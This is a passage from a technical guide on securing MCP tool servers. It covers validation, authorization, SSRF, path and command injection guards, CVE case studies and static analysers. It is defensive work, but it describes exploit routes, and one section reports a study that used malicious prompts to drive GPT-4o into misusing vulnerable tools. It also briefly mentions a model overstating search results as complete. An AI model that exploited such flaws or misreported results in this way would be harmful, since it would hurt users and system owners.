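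A plugin still needs to validate its inputs, even if, as both companies advertise, developers no longer have to check for badly formatted output and ask the model again. The application that calls the model turns strict mode on, and the plugin's builder often doesn't control that application. Other programs may also call the plugin with no model involved. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. A tester can check whether a server does this by sending `days_back` as 91 directly to it, since a published schema doesn't prove that the server validates inputs.

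Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol has allowed tool schemas to use any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) adds rules for doing this safely. Software must not automatically download parts of a schema from the network. If an outside part is missing and validation fails, the software should reject the schema rather than accept anything. It should also limit the time or complexity of validation, because a malicious schema could otherwise overload the validator. A builder who wants model providers to enforce the same schema has a reason to avoid the more elaborate keywords.

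Server-side validation therefore covers every caller and every limit, while structured output covers only calls from a model in strict mode and only the limits that the provider supports. Neither shows that an action is permitted. For example, order number 1042 satisfies the schema no matter who owns the order. The MCP specification likewise calls a handle issued by a server "a name, not a capability", and advises servers that can identify the caller to check the caller's authority every time the handle is used.

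### CVE-2025-65513, a URL that passed two checks

The page-fetching server with the flawed private-address check is called fetch-mcp. In simplified form, the code that Hou and colleagues reproduce works like this:

```typescript
const args = RequestPayloadSchema.parse(input);  // url must be a well-formed URL
if (is_ip_private(args.url)) throw new Error();  // meant to refuse private addresses
return fetch(args.url, { headers: args.headers });
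```

The first line worked as intended. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package* (2025), an advisory that refers to the software by its package name, identifies the mistake in the second line. The code passed the whole URL to a function that needed only the hostname, the part of a URL that identifies the machine. A complete URL begins with `http://` or `https://`, so it never looks like a private IP address, and the function refused nothing.

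MITRE's *CVE-2025-65513* (2025), the official catalogue entry, lists versions 1.0.2 and earlier as vulnerable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65513* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. Snyk advises users to upgrade to version 1.1.0, or to pass only the hostname to the function as a workaround. The workaround still doesn't block a domain name that points to a private address, which is the same flaw seen in `fetch_invoice`.

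The mistake was easy to make because the program represented both URLs and IP addresses as plain text. If the function had accepted only a dedicated IP address type, the compiler could have reported the error. A single test that requested a page from a private address and checked that the tool refused would also have exposed it. Tests that fetched only public pages would have passed, because the broken check let those requests through.

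The code also has a less obvious weakness. The schema that fetch-mcp published to models listed only `url`, but the schema it enforced also accepted `headers`, extra fields sent with a web request. Someone calling the server directly could therefore set headers, and a reviewer who read only the published schema would not know this. Some internal services answer only requests with a particular header, so control over headers can make request forgery more serious.

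OpenAI strongly recommends generating the schema and the program's data types from a single definition, or adding an automatic check that flags differences between them. Either would have revealed this discrepancy.

### Other ways validation fails

A server may accept numbers written as text. If it then compares them as text, character by character, "1000" counts as less than "500" and an excessive refund passes the limit. Servers often accept such input because of a default setting. Pydantic, a popular Python validation library, converts the text "30" to the number 30 and ignores undeclared fields unless the developer chooses stricter settings. Python itself doesn't enforce type annotations, so `order_id: int` protects `refund` only if the plugin's framework checks it.

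Validation also fails when a program checks one form of a value and uses another. The plugin auth-fetch-mcp, which is unrelated to fetch-mcp, passed the right part of the URL to its check for private addresses, but a computer's address for itself can be written in several ways. According to CraftedSignal (2026), the URL parser rewrote one of these into a form the check didn't recognise, so two of the plugin's tools could send requests to internal services. This flaw, CVE-2026-49857, affected versions up to 3.0.1. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857* explains that version 3.0.2 decodes the rewritten form before checking it, and passes on advice to repeat the check each time the browser moves to a new address.

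The same problem arises if a server checks a file name before decoding it, since decoding can produce characters that were not present during the check. The handler should parse a value once, check the result, and use that same result for the operation.

A recent MCP feature lets a server mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header, where a proxy or firewall can read it without parsing the message body. If the header and body contain different values, the firewall may approve one while the handler uses the other. The protocol now defines a `HeaderMismatch` error, and a server that relies on such a firewall should check that the two values match.

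Some checks run only in the client, such as a form that limits `amount`, a model in strict mode, or an application that compares arguments with the published schema before sending them. These checks catch honest mistakes early, but an attacker who can reach the server directly will skip them, so the server must also enforce every limit that matters for security.

### The cost in flexibility

Strict parameters make a plugin less useful for requests its designers didn't foresee. With the new `find_orders`, a customer can't search by product or look back further than 90 days. If the customer asks for a year of orders, the model may pass the nearest permitted value, 90, and then describe the results as complete. The tool can reduce this risk by including the period it searched in its result.

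A team could replace one flexible tool with many narrow ones, but this also has limits. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools in a request and 24 optional parameters across all of them. It advises developers who exceed these limits to reserve strict mode for the tools where a violation would cause real problems. The limits don't apply to validation on the server, so the remaining tools can still have strict schemas.

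Closed lists suit parameters whose possible values rarely change, such as an order's status. A list of every seller on the marketplace would soon be out of date and could exceed a provider's limits. For values like these, the tool can accept an identifier and look it up in the database.

How strict the parameters should be depends on what the tool can do. For `refund`, which moves money, the narrow version is nearly always worth the inconvenience. An order search can allow more freedom if the handler itself restricts every query to the customer's own records and the database account is read-only. The order desk could start with the three-parameter search and record the requests it has to turn down. If many customers ask for orders above a certain value, the team can add that condition, with its own range and tests.

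## Adding checks between a parameter and its effect

A schema can confirm that 1042 is a positive whole number, but it can't confirm that order 1042 belongs to the customer or that anybody asked for a refund. Checking such things requires information from outside the arguments, such as the login, the file system or the network. Some of these checks belong in the handler, while others work best in the database, the operating system or the screen the customer sees, where they still apply if the handler has a flaw.

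### Authorization for this user and this object

Authorization depends on reliably identifying the caller. OWASP recommends established identity schemes such as OAuth 2, a standard that lets a user give an application a limited token instead of a password. According to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), the July 2026 version of MCP requires the newer OAuth 2.1 but shifts more responsibility for other protections to developers.

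A genuine token may have been issued for a different service. On 20 October 2026, MCP's maintainers published five security advisories for the protocol's official TypeScript development kit, one of which concerned servers that accepted such tokens. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *MCP-SDK* that installing the update does not close this gap, because the developer also has to change a setting. Anyone approving a plugin built on the kit should therefore ask for a test that sends it another service's token, rather than rely on the version number.

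OWASP also suggests giving the plugin its own API key, so that the systems behind it can distinguish requests made through the plugin from those the user made directly. The marketplace's payment service could then cap refunds through the assistant at 500 euros and require larger ones to be made on the website.

After identifying the caller, the handler has to check that the object belongs to them. `refund` needs the ownership check that `save_report` already makes by calling `own_order`. A schema can't make this check because which orders are valid depends on the customer.

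This layer usually fails because a developer forgets the check when adding a new tool, or checks one argument and overlooks another. A team can make these omissions harder by removing every function that can load an order without a `session`.

### A guard for each kind of operation

A guard has to suit the operation that receives the value.

| Operation | Guard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
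| SQL query | Bound parameters, which send the query and its values to the database separately | Binding does not work for column names or sort orders, which need a fixed list |
| Operating system command | An array of arguments instead of one shell string | The program may treat a value that begins with a hyphen as an option |
| File access | Resolve the path fully, then check its folder | Another process may swap a folder between the check and the access |
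| Web request | Check the network address, connect to that same address, and repeat after every redirect | A harmful public website still passes |

A shell is the program that interprets typed commands, including the characters that separate one command from the next. If a handler builds a single string for the shell, such a character in an argument can start a second command. An array avoids the shell, and the operating system passes each element to the chosen program unchanged:

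```python
subprocess.run("git diff " + ref, shell=True)   # unsafe: a shell interprets ref
subprocess.run(["git", "diff", ref])            # no shell, but ref may act as an option
```

The second line is still flawed because Git, like most command-line programs, treats a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one of Git's options writes output to a file. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* describes how two tools in the MCP project's own Git server passed such values to Git, so a caller could overwrite files. The repaired server rejects values that begin with a hyphen and checks that Git recognises any other value as a version of the code.

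Resolving a path means replacing every reference to a parent folder and every symbolic link (an entry that points to another location) with the real location. A check made before this step can approve a path that leads outside the allowed folder. The check also has to compare paths folder by folder, because `/srv/reports-old` begins with the same characters as `/srv/reports` but is a different folder.

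Operating systems can complicate these checks. AgentKit Works' *Why does the official MCP filesystem server keep breaking on Windows?* (2026) lists four issues in the MCP project's file server that were still open in November 2026. In one, a path gets past the check by using the Windows notation for attaching a second stream of data to a file. Another is a partly fixed flaw that someone can exploit by swapping a parent folder.

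For a web request, the guard has to look up the hostname's IP address, refuse the request if that address is private, and otherwise connect to the address it checked. If the HTTP library looks up the hostname again, DNS rebinding can give it a different address. The guard has to repeat these steps for every redirect, since each one leads to a new destination.

These checks are easy to get wrong, even for a developer who knows the problem. Version 1.1.0 of fetch-mcp, which fixed CVE-2025-65513, has its own critical SSRF flaw in the two functions that validate the URL and the resolved address. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) rates the flaw 9.2 out of 10 and lists 1.2.0 as the fixed version.

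### Permissions, confirmation, isolation and logging

Limited permissions reduce the damage when a guard fails. The order desk's single database account can read and change every table, so an injection flaw in a search tool puts every record at risk. Giving `find_orders` a separate account that can only read the orders table would protect the data from changes.

That account could still read other customers' orders. Some databases can limit each query to one customer's rows, which prevents this as long as the plugin takes the customer number from `session` and the query cannot change that number. Permissions also tend to grow over time, and if all four tools share an account, a table that one tool needs becomes available to the other three.

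Confirmation helps prevent actions that a customer is entitled to take but never wanted. OWASP recommends manual approval for any action by a sensitive plugin. The application has to build the confirmation message from the exact values the handler will use, because an attacker who can influence the model can also influence any message it writes. The customer's click must reach the server by a route the model cannot write to. Each approval should cover one order and one amount, so a later call cannot reuse it.

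People who see too many confirmation messages stop reading them, so the order desk should ask for confirmation before a refund but not before a search. Confirmation also does not stop a dishonest customer, who will approve a refund they are not owed.

Isolation limits what the handler's process can reach, for example by running it in a container with its own files and network routes. If `fetch_invoice` runs on a network segment with no route to the marketplace's internal services, a mistake in the address check no longer exposes them. The process can still send data to any public website it can reach. Adding a shared folder or a password to the container for convenience also weakens the isolation.

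Logging lets staff discover and reverse misuse, though it comes too late to prevent it. A useful log records the customer, tool, arguments and outcome of each call, including refused calls. Refusals for consecutive order numbers suggest somebody is guessing them. Logs fail if nobody reads them or if the process they describe can edit them. They can also carry an attacker's text to a model that later summarises them, as with the Kubernetes server whose log output could influence a later tool call.

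### The order desk after repair

The code below assumes that the server has already validated every argument against the stricter schemas. `REPORTS` is the fully resolved path of the reports folder, which has a subfolder for each customer.

```python
SORT = {"newest": "created DESC", "oldest": "created", "highest_total": "total_cents DESC"}

def find_orders(session, status, days_back, sort):
    sql = ("SELECT id, status, total_cents, created FROM orders "
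           "WHERE customer_id = ? AND status = ? AND created >= ? "
           "ORDER BY " + SORT[sort])
    return read_only_db.query(sql, [session.customer_id, status, days_ago(days_back)])

def save_report(session, order_id, name):
    order = own_order(session, order_id)
    folder = REPORTS / str(session.customer_id)
    path = (folder / f"{name}.txt").resolve()
    if path.parent != folder:
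        raise Refused()
    with open(path, "x") as file:              # "x": fail if the file already exists
        file.write(summary(order))

def fetch_invoice(session, order_id):
    url = own_order(session, order_id).invoice_url
    for _ in range(4):                         # one request and up to three redirects
        address = lookup(https_host(url))      # refuses anything but https
        if not is_public(address):
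            raise Refused()
        reply = get(url, connect_to=address, follow_redirects=False)
        if not reply.is_redirect:
            return reply.body
        url = urljoin(url, reply.headers["Location"])
    raise Refused()

def refund(session, order_id, amount):         # amount in cents
    order = own_order(session, order_id)
    confirm(session, order, amount)            # the customer clicks outside the chat
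    with lock(order.id):
        if amount > refundable(order.id):
            raise Refused()
        return payments.refund(order.id, amount)
```

`find_orders` binds the three values and picks the sort order from its own table.

`save_report` gives each customer a separate folder, so one customer can't overwrite another's report. It also rejects any write that would replace one of the customer's own earlier files.

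`fetch_invoice` no longer accepts a URL from the model. The network check is still necessary because the URL in the marketplace's database was entered by the seller, who may be dishonest. `is_public` must reject private network addresses, the server's own address, and the special addresses where cloud platforms provide credentials. These checks don't make the invoice's text safe for the model to process.

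That is one reason for the confirmation in `refund`. The ownership check comes first, so the customer is never asked to confirm a refund on somebody else's order. `refundable` applies the marketplace's rules, such as requiring that the goods have been returned, and subtracts earlier refunds. The lock prevents two simultaneous calls from both passing that test and together paying out too much.

### The arithmetic of layers

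Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent. The share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, covering 5% of attacks. All of those get through. Each check also misses another 5% of attacks, which is 0.05/0.95 or about 5.3% of the attacks outside the blind spot. If those other misses are independent, the total is

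0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%. That is 50 times the estimate for independent checks. A fourth check with the same blind spot would leave the result at 5% or more. A check of a different kind that misses 10% of attacks everywhere, including in the blind spot, would cut it to about 0.5%.

Several checks can easily share a blind spot. A schema pattern, a handler and a firewall that all inspect the text of a URL will all accept a public domain name that points to a private address. A request sent from a network segment with no internal routes can't reach that address, regardless of the URL's text.

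The calculation also assumes that attacks are a random sample, but an attacker who finds a kind of input the checks miss can use it every time. Teams rarely know the miss rates of their own checks, so a reviewer gains more by writing down the assumption behind each check and looking for one that several checks share.

### Repeated repairs to the Git server

The MCP project's Git server, `mcp-server-git`, is a reference implementation that other developers copy. Its `--repository` setting is supposed to confine it to one repository. Between September 2025 and October 2026, the maintainers fixed five flaws that let calls reach files they shouldn't.

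| Repaired in | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2025.9.25 | CVE-2025-68143: `git_init` could create a repository in any folder the server could access | Removed the tool |
| 2025.12.18 | CVE-2025-68144: `git_diff` and `git_checkout` treated some values as options, which could overwrite files | Rejects a leading hyphen and checks that Git knows the value |
| 2025.12.18 | CVE-2025-68145: the server did not compare the `repo_path` argument with the permitted repository | Resolves both paths and compares them |
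| 2026.1.14 | CVE-2026-27735: `git_add` accepted files outside the repository | Passes the files to Git's own command, which rejects them |
| 2026.10.28 | A nested folder could point Git to another repository | New version |

Removing `git_init` applied the principle of least privilege. According to GitLab's summary of the advisory, the server should operate only on existing repositories, so it didn't need a tool that created them.

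OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describes a standard check in which the server follows symbolic links in both paths and then confirms that one lies inside the other. Miggo's *CVE-2025-68145* adds that the developers put this check at the start of every tool call, so new tools get it automatically. But the check examined only `repo_path`. `git_add` also takes a list of files to add, and the library function behind it did not check whether relative paths stayed inside the repository. A caller could stage an outside file and then, as OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026) warns, send it elsewhere with the repository's next upload.

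The January repair switched to Git's command-line program, which does enforce the boundary. The switch also passes more arguments to a program that treats arguments with leading hyphens as options, so testers should try such values on `git_add` too.

The October flaw bypassed the path check. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out of its* (rulestack, 2026) reports that a folder inside the permitted repository could contain a `.git` file that pointed to another location, and tool calls could then read and change the repository there. Git normally keeps its data in a folder called `.git`, but it also accepts a text file of that name that gives the data's location. Resolving the path doesn't follow such a file because it is not a symbolic link, so the path stayed inside the boundary even though Git was working outside it.

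Isolation could have prevented most of this. If the operator had run the server in a container that held only the one repository, calls to other repositories would have failed. The flaw in `git_diff` could still have overwritten files within the repository. The `--repository` setting relies on application code to enforce a boundary that the operating system can enforce more simply.

A fix also helps only those who install it. According to rulestack, the configuration in the project's instructions doesn't specify a version, so an operator can't tell from that file which version is running. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents, drawing on their training data, install abandoned MCP servers with serious flaws that nobody is fixing.

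### The same SSRF flaw at five organisations

By October 2026, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed the same kind of flaw in their MCP servers. Each server built a web request from a value the agent supplied, without checking where the address led. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the reports, all by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin.

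CVE-2026-14540, a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity of 8.0 out of 10. The toolbox sanitized its inputs, but NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* explains that the component that sent requests did not control redirects. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-14540* adds that the component did not check the target's network address either. An attacker could supply a path that made the intended website redirect the request, and the toolbox would follow the redirect to an internal service. Stricter checks on the argument would have been a poor remedy because the harmful address arrived in the website's reply. Google instead added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and protection against DNS rebinding.

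JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. The first checked the domain against a list of permitted domains, but the second fetched any URL. According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan had adapted the component from an AWS project that never fetched the caller's URL, so JPMorgan's changes apparently introduced the flaw. A review that inspected only the first tool and assumed the second worked the same way would have missed it. Weaviate chose the narrowest fix, restricting the relevant setting to Google's own API hosts.

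Mohiuddin had argued in May that the design of MCP servers makes this mistake likely, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make it. Five separate organisations fit that prediction. These cases don't show how common the flaw is, because Mohiuddin was looking for it and Stanciuc doesn't say how many servers passed. Google's case has a public advisory, but much of the detail about the others comes from Mohiuddin. He also says that five US federal MCP servers still have unresolved findings, including one that handles veterans' claims.

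### Security warnings in tool descriptions

Fixing code takes time, and a company that uses someone else's plugin may not be able to change its code. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose adding warnings to the text that tells the model what each tool does.

They first collected 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In 43 of them, untrusted input reached a dangerous operation. Command injection accounted for 27 cases and path traversal for nine. Path traversal was the most common flaw in the 11 server records that He and colleagues gathered, so neither collection gives testers a reliable basis for ranking the two.

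Developers had repaired 41 of the 53. The average repair changed 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files, though a few large rewrites could account for much of that. Nineteen repairs replaced the unsafe implementation, 17 cleaned or checked the input, three removed a feature and two isolated the program. Four of the 41 were still exploitable afterwards. The paper's main example is Markdownify, a plugin that converts web pages. Its developer added a check that refused private addresses, but a user later pointed out that every known way around the code it was based on also worked on the new check.

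Maintainers repaired flaws an average of 37.3 days after the public report. The flaws they had not repaired had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Shi and colleagues judged that maintainers had treated 33 of the 53 cases as a high priority and eight as a low priority. In nine cases the maintainers replied but repaired nothing, and in three they did not respond.

Existing tool descriptions give models little security guidance. Of 1,856 tools in 100 popular servers, only 130 (7%) had descriptions that included any security restriction or warning against misuse.

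The proposed system, SpellSmith, examines a tool's name, description and schema, and estimates which parameters could be dangerous. It then rewrites the description to name the likely flaw and the kinds of request the model should refuse. In a separate step called reflection, the application prompts the model to reconsider each call before the call runs.

The researchers tested this with 792 malicious prompts based on the real vulnerabilities, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how many prompts succeeded at least once, calculated from the paper's percentages.

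| Tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 506 (63.89%) | 25 (3.16%) |
| General warning about this class of flaw | 225 (28.41%) | 12 (1.52%) |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 101 (12.75%) | 4 (0.51%) |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 72 (9.09%) | 1 (0.13%) |

The last cell is the paper's main result, but a plugin's builder controls only the description, because reflection is part of the application that calls the model. A builder who relied only on the description's wording would get the 9.09% result, with 72 prompts still succeeding.

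A warning about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as one about the right flaw, perhaps because any specific warning makes the model more cautious in general. That would be a problem if the model also refused legitimate requests, but the experiment included none, so a model that rejected every call would have scored a perfect 0%.

Shi and colleagues say that SpellSmith is about as effective as repairing the code, at much lower cost. They did not test repaired servers, so their experiment can't support that comparison. They also used only one model, from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to both the attacks and the warnings.

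The code would still need checks even if the description's wording got a perfect score, because programs can call the server without a model, and a model can't learn from any description who owns order 1042.

Warnings are still worth adding, because they take little work and a company can deploy them the day somebody reports a flaw. If a purchased plugin has a serious flaw, switching off the affected tool until the supplier fixes it is safer than asking the model to use it carefully.

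## Static testing: finding flaws by reading the code

A static analyser can find the flaw in the original `save_report` before anyone runs the order desk. It needs only the source code, so a developer can use it on every change without a test database or a payment account. It also covers code branches that tests rarely reach. However, its findings depend on its rules, and standard rules often don't mark a tool's arguments as untrusted.

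### How an analyser traces an argument

The original `save_report` hands the finished path to a helper, `write_file`. Suppose the two functions look like this:

```python
def save_report(session, order_id, name):
    order = own_order(session, order_id)
    write_file("/srv/reports/" + name, summary(order))

def write_file(path, text):
    with open(path, "w") as file:
        file.write(text)
```

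The analyser parses the code into a syntax tree, which records the code's structure, for example that `+` joins a fixed piece of text to `name`. From the tree it builds a call graph, which shows which functions call which, and a data-flow graph, which shows where each value can go next. Its rules mark some points in these graphs as sources, sinks or guards. It then searches for paths from a source to a sink that don't pass through a suitable guard.

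In `save_report`, it would find this path:

1. `name` arrives as a tool argument (the source).
2. The handler joins `name` to the folder path.
3. The handler passes the result to `write_file`, which calls it `path`.
4. `open` creates or overwrites the file at `path` (the sink).

Nothing on the way checks where the path leads, so the analyser reports a possible path traversal.

Step 2 produces a new value, the joined path, so an analysis that followed only unchanged values would stop tracking `name` there. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Swift*, part of the documentation for its analyser CodeQL, explains that taint tracking extends ordinary data flow to include steps that do not preserve the value.

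Step 3 crosses from one function to another. GitHub distinguishes local data flow, which stays within a function, from global data flow, which covers the whole program. Local analysis is fast and precise enough for many rules, but here it would find only a call to a helper in `save_report` and a file name of unknown origin in `write_file`. Global analysis connects the two but takes more time and computing power, so GitHub advises developers to narrow down the sources and sinks.

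Some tools only match patterns, such as any shell command built from joined text. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, works largely this way. Pattern matching can catch a dangerous call within a single line, but it cannot trace where `path` came from. To catch the flaw in `write_file`, a pattern would have to flag every `open` call whose file name is a variable, and most of those calls are harmless.

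Whether a path is a flaw also depends on its source. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in JavaScript and TypeScript* builds an example query that follows command-line arguments into a function that reads files. GitHub notes that this is not a problem in itself, because people who run a program on their own computer are normally allowed to choose which file it reads. The same path is dangerous if it starts from an argument that a seller's message can influence.

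Guards are harder to define than sinks. The repaired `save_report` resolves the path and compares its folder with the customer's. An analyser that doesn't recognise this check will still report the handler as flawed.

An analyser can also overestimate the protection a check provides. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner for Python agent code that gives each finding a confidence score. Findings inside tool functions start at 0.90, a recognised check multiplies the score by 0.20, and the scanner hides anything below 0.30. One recognised check is `isinstance`, which tests a value's type. If no other adjustment applied, checking that `name` is text would cut the score to 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 and hide the finding, even though a harmful file name is also text.

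### Why `refund` yields no report

The original `refund` passes `order_id` straight to `payments.refund`. An analyser's standard rules don't list a marketplace's own payment function as a sink, so the analyser reports nothing.

The team could add that function to the list, but the analyser would then report the repaired handler as well, because the order number has to reach the payment service in both versions. The original is flawed because it never calls `own_order`, and a search for dangerous paths doesn't check for missing calls. Hou and colleagues likewise exclude authorization and business-logic flaws from the scope of their analyser, MCP-BiFlow, unless they appear as unsafe flows of data.

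A rule written for this one plugin could require every handler with an `order_id` parameter to call `own_order` before doing anything else with the number. That rule would flag the original `refund` and accept the repaired one. It works because the team knows what `own_order` is for, information a general analyser lacks. The rule still can't check whether `own_order` compares the right values or whether the customer wanted a refund.

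### Why standard rules miss plugins

Static analysers have rules that recognise the entry points of web frameworks and treat the data in incoming requests as a source. In Flask, for example, a line above a function gives the web address it answers. A tool's handler may look like any other function, and the code that registers it may be in a different file. If no rule recognises the registration, the analyser doesn't treat the handler's arguments as a source, so it misses flaws that start with them even if its list of sinks is complete.

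Analyser makers add this knowledge one framework at a time. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026) lists new sources for Razor Pages, a Microsoft framework for building web pages, so that CodeQL's SQL injection rule, which already covered the sink, could find flaws in Razor Pages code.

Plugins are a harder case because developers register tools in many ways. Hou and colleagues examined 100 MCP projects in Python and 100 in JavaScript or its typed variant TypeScript:

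| How the project registers tools | Python | JavaScript and TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Declares each tool directly, for example with a decorator (a label above the function) | 54 | 30 |
| Passes the handler to a registration function | 1 | 14 |
| Sends all calls to one function, which picks the handler by the tool's name | 13 | 44 |
| Other, mixed or unrecognised | 32 | 12 |

A rule that recognises only direct declarations would cover just over half of the Python projects and less than a third of the others. In the third row, the analyser must also match each branch to its tool. Otherwise it mixes up the tools' arguments and reports paths that no call can take.

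Some vendors have started to close the gap. Roth (2025), in *Snyk Code*, announced that from 23 July 2025 Snyk's commercial analyser would trace data from MCP entry points. The tracing covers the official Python and TypeScript development kits, the popular FastMCP framework, and Spring AI for Java.

A rule with "prompt injection" in its name may not cover handlers. CodeQL's July 2026 release added one for JavaScript that looks for user-supplied text flowing into a model's system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. GitHub had also added an experimental prompt injection rule for Python. Checking the text that goes into a model helps whoever builds the chat application, but the order desk needs rules that check the arguments the model produces.

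### A rule that treats tool arguments as untrusted

A team doesn't have to wait for its vendor. In pseudocode, a rule for path traversal in a plugin could look like this:

```text
for each function f in the plugin:
    if f has a @tool decorator
       or the code passes f to add_tool or registerTool
       or the function that receives tools/call messages calls f:
        mark every parameter of f except session as SOURCE

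mark the file name in every call to open as SINK
mark "resolve the path, then check its folder" as GUARD

report every path from a SOURCE to a SINK with no GUARD on it
```

Without the exception for `session`, the analyser would also report harmless uses of the customer number. The team can reuse the same sources with other sinks, such as database queries and web requests.

CodeQL accepts custom sources and sinks. Since August 2026, according to GitHub (2026), custom models for JavaScript and TypeScript can mark the exports of a specific file as sources or sinks. That suits a plugin that keeps its handlers in one file.

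With suitable sinks added, the rule should give these results for the order desk:

| Tool | Original handler | Repaired handler |
|---|---|---|
| `find_orders` | Reports `filter` reaching the SQL query | No report, because the database receives the values separately |
| `save_report` | Reports `name` reaching `open` | No report, if the analyser recognises the folder check |
| `fetch_invoice` | Reports `url`, unless the analyser accepts `looks_private` as a guard | No report, with or without the address check |
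| `refund` | No report | No report |

The result for the repaired `fetch_invoice` could mislead a reviewer. The invoice's address still comes from a seller, but the handler now reads it from the database, and the rule treats only tool arguments as sources. If a developer later deleted the check on network addresses, the analyser would still report nothing. To catch this, the team has to mark the stored `invoice_url` as a source too.

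Some newer rules look for flaws in the guards themselves. CodeQL's July 2026 release includes an experimental rule that flags checks that reject private IPv4 addresses but miss the same addresses wrapped in IPv6 format. A rule like this could help a team check `is_public`.

Before trusting a clean result, the team should run the analyser on the flawed handlers. If it misses the flaw in the original `save_report`, then finding no flaws in other file operations is only weak evidence that they are safe. The team can keep the flawed versions in the test suite, outside the released plugin, to detect whether an update to the analyser or the plugin's framework has stopped the rule from working.

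AGENT AUDIT has ready-made rules of this kind and recognises 12 ways of declaring a tool in Python. It can scan about 22,000 lines in under a second, but it follows data only within one function, so it would lose track of `save_report`'s path at `write_file` unless the team marked that helper as a sink. On a benchmark built by Zhang and colleagues, AGENT AUDIT found 40 of 42 flaws with six false alarms. Bandit found 11 and Semgrep, another widely used scanner, found 10, both without false alarms. Of the 42 flaws, 22 concerned MCP configuration files or exposed credentials, so the comparison only partly measures how well the tools find flaws in handlers.

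### MCP-BiFlow's results on known flaws

MCP-BiFlow, which Hou and colleagues presented in May 2026, shows that an analyser can find much more when it accounts for how plugins work. It recognises 10 ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of passing a call to its handler, and links the two so that it can analyse each tool separately. It then traces both the caller's arguments and the outside content that the plugin returns to the model.

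For arguments, the analyser traces forward from a tool's arguments to the values they can influence, and backward from a sink to the values that can influence it. Only values found in both directions can lie on a dangerous path. The analyser keeps a candidate if these values form a complete path from source to sink and no effective guard blocks it. It makes most of these decisions with fixed rules, and uses a language model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to help assess a candidate only when the code leaves it unclear whether a caller controls a value or whether a guard stops it.

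The researchers collected 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers and ran five analysers on them. Nineteen involved running commands or code, ten involved files, one involved a database query and two were SSRF. Recall is the share of real flaws that a test reports.

| Analyser | Flaws found, out of 32 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 1 | 3.1% |
| Semgrep | 8 | 25.0% |
| Snyk Code | 10 | 31.3% |
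| MCPScan, a scanner made for MCP | 11 | 34.4% |
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 | 93.8% |

Hou and colleagues attribute CodeQL's result to its default queries, which did not model how MCP servers expose tools. VIPER-MCP, which adds custom rules to CodeQL, provides further evidence that many such misses were due to a lack of suitable rules rather than to the engine. Semgrep found flaws visible in a single dangerous call but missed those that passed through helper functions. Snyk Code did better partly because it already recognised some MCP entry points.

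MCPScan cannot analyse at least six of the cases, including all four in the MCP project's Git server, so its overall score understates its detection rate within its scope. It found 11 of the 26 or fewer cases it can analyse, or at least 42%.

The paper is inconsistent about which two flaws MCP-BiFlow missed. Its text lists CVE-2025-61685, in the Mastra framework, and CVE-2025-65513, the fetch-mcp flaw. Its results table lists the fetch-mcp flaw as found and CVE-2026-2178, in a plugin for Apple's Xcode, as missed. According to the text, the misses came from gaps in following JavaScript values, for instance through a function passed to another function. A team with a JavaScript plugin should include such code in its test cases.

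All 32 cases are vulnerable, so the benchmark can't measure precision, the share of a tool's reports that are real flaws. An analyser that flagged every function in every server would score 100%. MCP-BiFlow's developers also chose the cases, so its rules may work better on these cases than on other code.

### What MCP-BiFlow found in 15,452 repositories

The larger study gives a better idea of the work that follows a scan. Hou and colleagues started with 75,380 links from three public registries, then removed duplicates and projects that were not MCP servers or were otherwise unsuitable. This left 15,452 repositories in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. MCP-BiFlow merged near-identical results and reported 549 groups of candidate flaws in 424 servers.

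In a first manual review, the researchers considered 278 groups worth reporting, set 55 aside for further judgment and rejected 216. In 122 of the rejected groups, the user's input did not control where a request went. In another 53, the destination was fixed or came only from the configuration. In 21 more, validation in the code prevented an argument from altering a shell command. In a final review with stricter criteria, they confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers and rejected everything else.

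About half of the candidates survived the first review and about a fifth survived the second. Hou and colleagues caution against treating the final share as the tool's precision, because they applied conservative standards before reporting flaws to developers. A team with a similar analyser will probably still have to dismiss many of its reports. The reasons for rejection suggest that review is quicker if the team first checks whether a caller can choose the value, and studies the guard only if so.

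Of the 118 paths, 111 led to code execution, five to a database query and two to SSRF. In 97 of them, the sink was `exec`, `execSync` or a common variant named `execAsync`, all of which run a shell command from JavaScript. A reviewer can search for those three names in a few minutes without an analyser.

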